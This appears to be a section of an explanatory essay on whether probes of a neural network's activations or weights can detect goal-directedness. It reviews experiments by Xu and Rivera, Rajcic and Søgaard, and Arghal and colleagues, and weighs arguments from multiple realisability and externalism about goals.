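Xu and Rivera tried to detect from a network's activations whether it is goal-directed. They started from the idea that a goal is more like a reward for reaching a few states than a reward spread over every state. Such *sparse* rewards are simpler to describe, and a policy has to look further ahead to do well on them.

A language model has no obvious equivalent of these states, so they varied its training instead. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in a set of solutions to maths problems. They trained another copy to predict only one randomly chosen token in each solution, as a stand-in for sparse rewards. They then trained a classifier to tell the two copies apart by their activations. When they tested it on copies trained with a different set of maths problems, it rated the one-token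 copy as the most sparsely trained, a ten-token copy as the next and the all-token copy as the least. They report an accuracy of over 70%.

The classifier had learned something that carried over to new data, but this was probably not goal-directedness. The loss for a whole text is the average of the losses for its words, so a randomly chosen word gives the same loss on average. Both copies were therefore learning the same task and differed mainly in how much information they got from each text. The classifier may instead have detected how noisy or thorough the training was.

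In a further test, closer to the original idea, Xu and Rivera applied the classifier to a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between whole answers. The classifier identified this model as sparsely trained with about 66% accuracy, a result they describe as preliminary.

Their simpler experiments also give reasons for caution. In small random environments, where they could calculate the best policy for each reward function, their classifiers couldn't reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards spread everywhere. In a taxi game, a more complex classifier learned the distinction. But when they altered a trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated it about as goal-directed as the original. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that nobody has an independent way of checking which networks are goal-directed,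 so it is hard to know what such a classifier has learned.

### Why weights are harder to read

By contrast, the classifiers that Rajcic and Søgaard trained on the weights of small networks couldn't tell which of two tasks each network had learned. Both tasks were to separate two clusters of points, and only the positions and spreads of the clusters differed. A more flexible classifier did no better than a linear one. Rajcic and Søgaard attribute this to networks being able to achieve the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

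A tiny network shows how this could happen. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. For the first task, the output should equal the input, so ab must be 1. For the second, the output should have the opposite sign, so ab must be −1. The weights (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) both perform the first task, while (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5) both perform the second. You can't tell the task from either weight alone, and no straight line separates the weights for one task from those for the other, but you can tell the task by multiplying the two weights. A classifier might fail on a larger network because it hasn't learned the right calculation.

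Larger networks also have many equivalent arrangements. If a layer has ten units, we can put them in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does, as long as each unit keeps its connections. A thousand examples may be far too few for a classifier to learn that these orders are equivalent. Rajcic and Søgaard don't say how many layers or units their networks had, so we can't tell how much this affected their result.

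This problem hardly arises for probes of a single large model. GPT-OSS-20B has the same units in the same places whichever grid it is given, so what a probe learns from some grids can apply to others. Xu and Rivera's copies of Llama also started from the same network, and their training probably preserved most of its organisation. The experiment with small networks is therefore weak evidence about whether such probes can work, but it is a reason to doubt that a probe trained on one model would work on another that was trained separately.

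The probes also had different targets. Rajcic and Søgaard wanted to identify the task a network had learned, whereas Arghal and colleagues read the position of a goal that the prompt had specified. Reading the position of a specified goal doesn't show that we could discover a goal nobody had told the model to pursue.

### One goal, many mechanisms

The experiment draws on a general argument from *multiple realisability*, the idea that different internal mechanisms can produce the same property. The robot mouse with a map and the one with two smell sensors both reach the cheese, but the second has no map inside it. A single system may also use several mechanisms. A language model might head straight for the goal on an open grid but follow the walls in a maze, so a probe trained only on open grids could miss what it does in mazes.

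This is a strong argument against a universal goal detector that works by recognising one internal pattern. It also means that a probe's failure is weak evidence that a system has no goal. But we can still find out how a particular system works. A mechanical thermostat may store its setting in the position of a screw and a digital one in a memory cell. We can find the setting in each by changing the screw's position or the cell's contents and watching the temperature.

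A realist can therefore say that the mechanisms share a causal role rather than a form. On this view, experiments that change the activations matter more than probes that only read them. The attempts on GPT-OSS-20B show that it can be hard to find the right part to change when the information is spread across many layers.

### Goals that depend on the surroundings

The other argument is *externalism* about goals, the view that what a system pursues depends partly on its environment. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of an astronaut who thinks she is travelling to the Evening Star. An astronomer can tell her that she is really on her way to Venus, because the Evening Star is Venus. In another example, a therapist tells a client that she is really looking for recognition.

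The astronaut's case supports the conclusion better than the client's, since nothing in the astronaut's head has to connect the Evening Star with the name "Venus". The client may be unaware of her need for recognition and still have something in her brain that represents it, so her case shows only that people can be wrong about their own goals.

Two delivery robots in different buildings could run the same program and store the same destination, (3, 5). Those coordinates are the pharmacy in one building and the kitchen in the other. A perfect probe would read (3, 5) in both robots. To know that one is going to the pharmacy, we also need the building's floor plan.

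Examining an agent's internals may be useful even if it is incomplete. If we know the building's layout, reading (3, 5) from the robot's internal state tells us where it will go before it moves. Arghal and colleagues could interpret their probes this way because they had designed the grids and knew what each letter meant. This would be harder with an agent on the open internet, where the same internal state might lead to very different results on different websites.

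Rajcic and Søgaard propose that researchers stop trying to measure goals inside a system and watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, including simulations with other agents. This would take the environment into account again, and researchers wouldn't have to decide beforehand what a goal looks like inside a network. They admit that people may later use the agents in ways the simulation didn't include. As in the maze with a warm lamp above the cheese, researchers also can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation the simulation contains, however long they watch.
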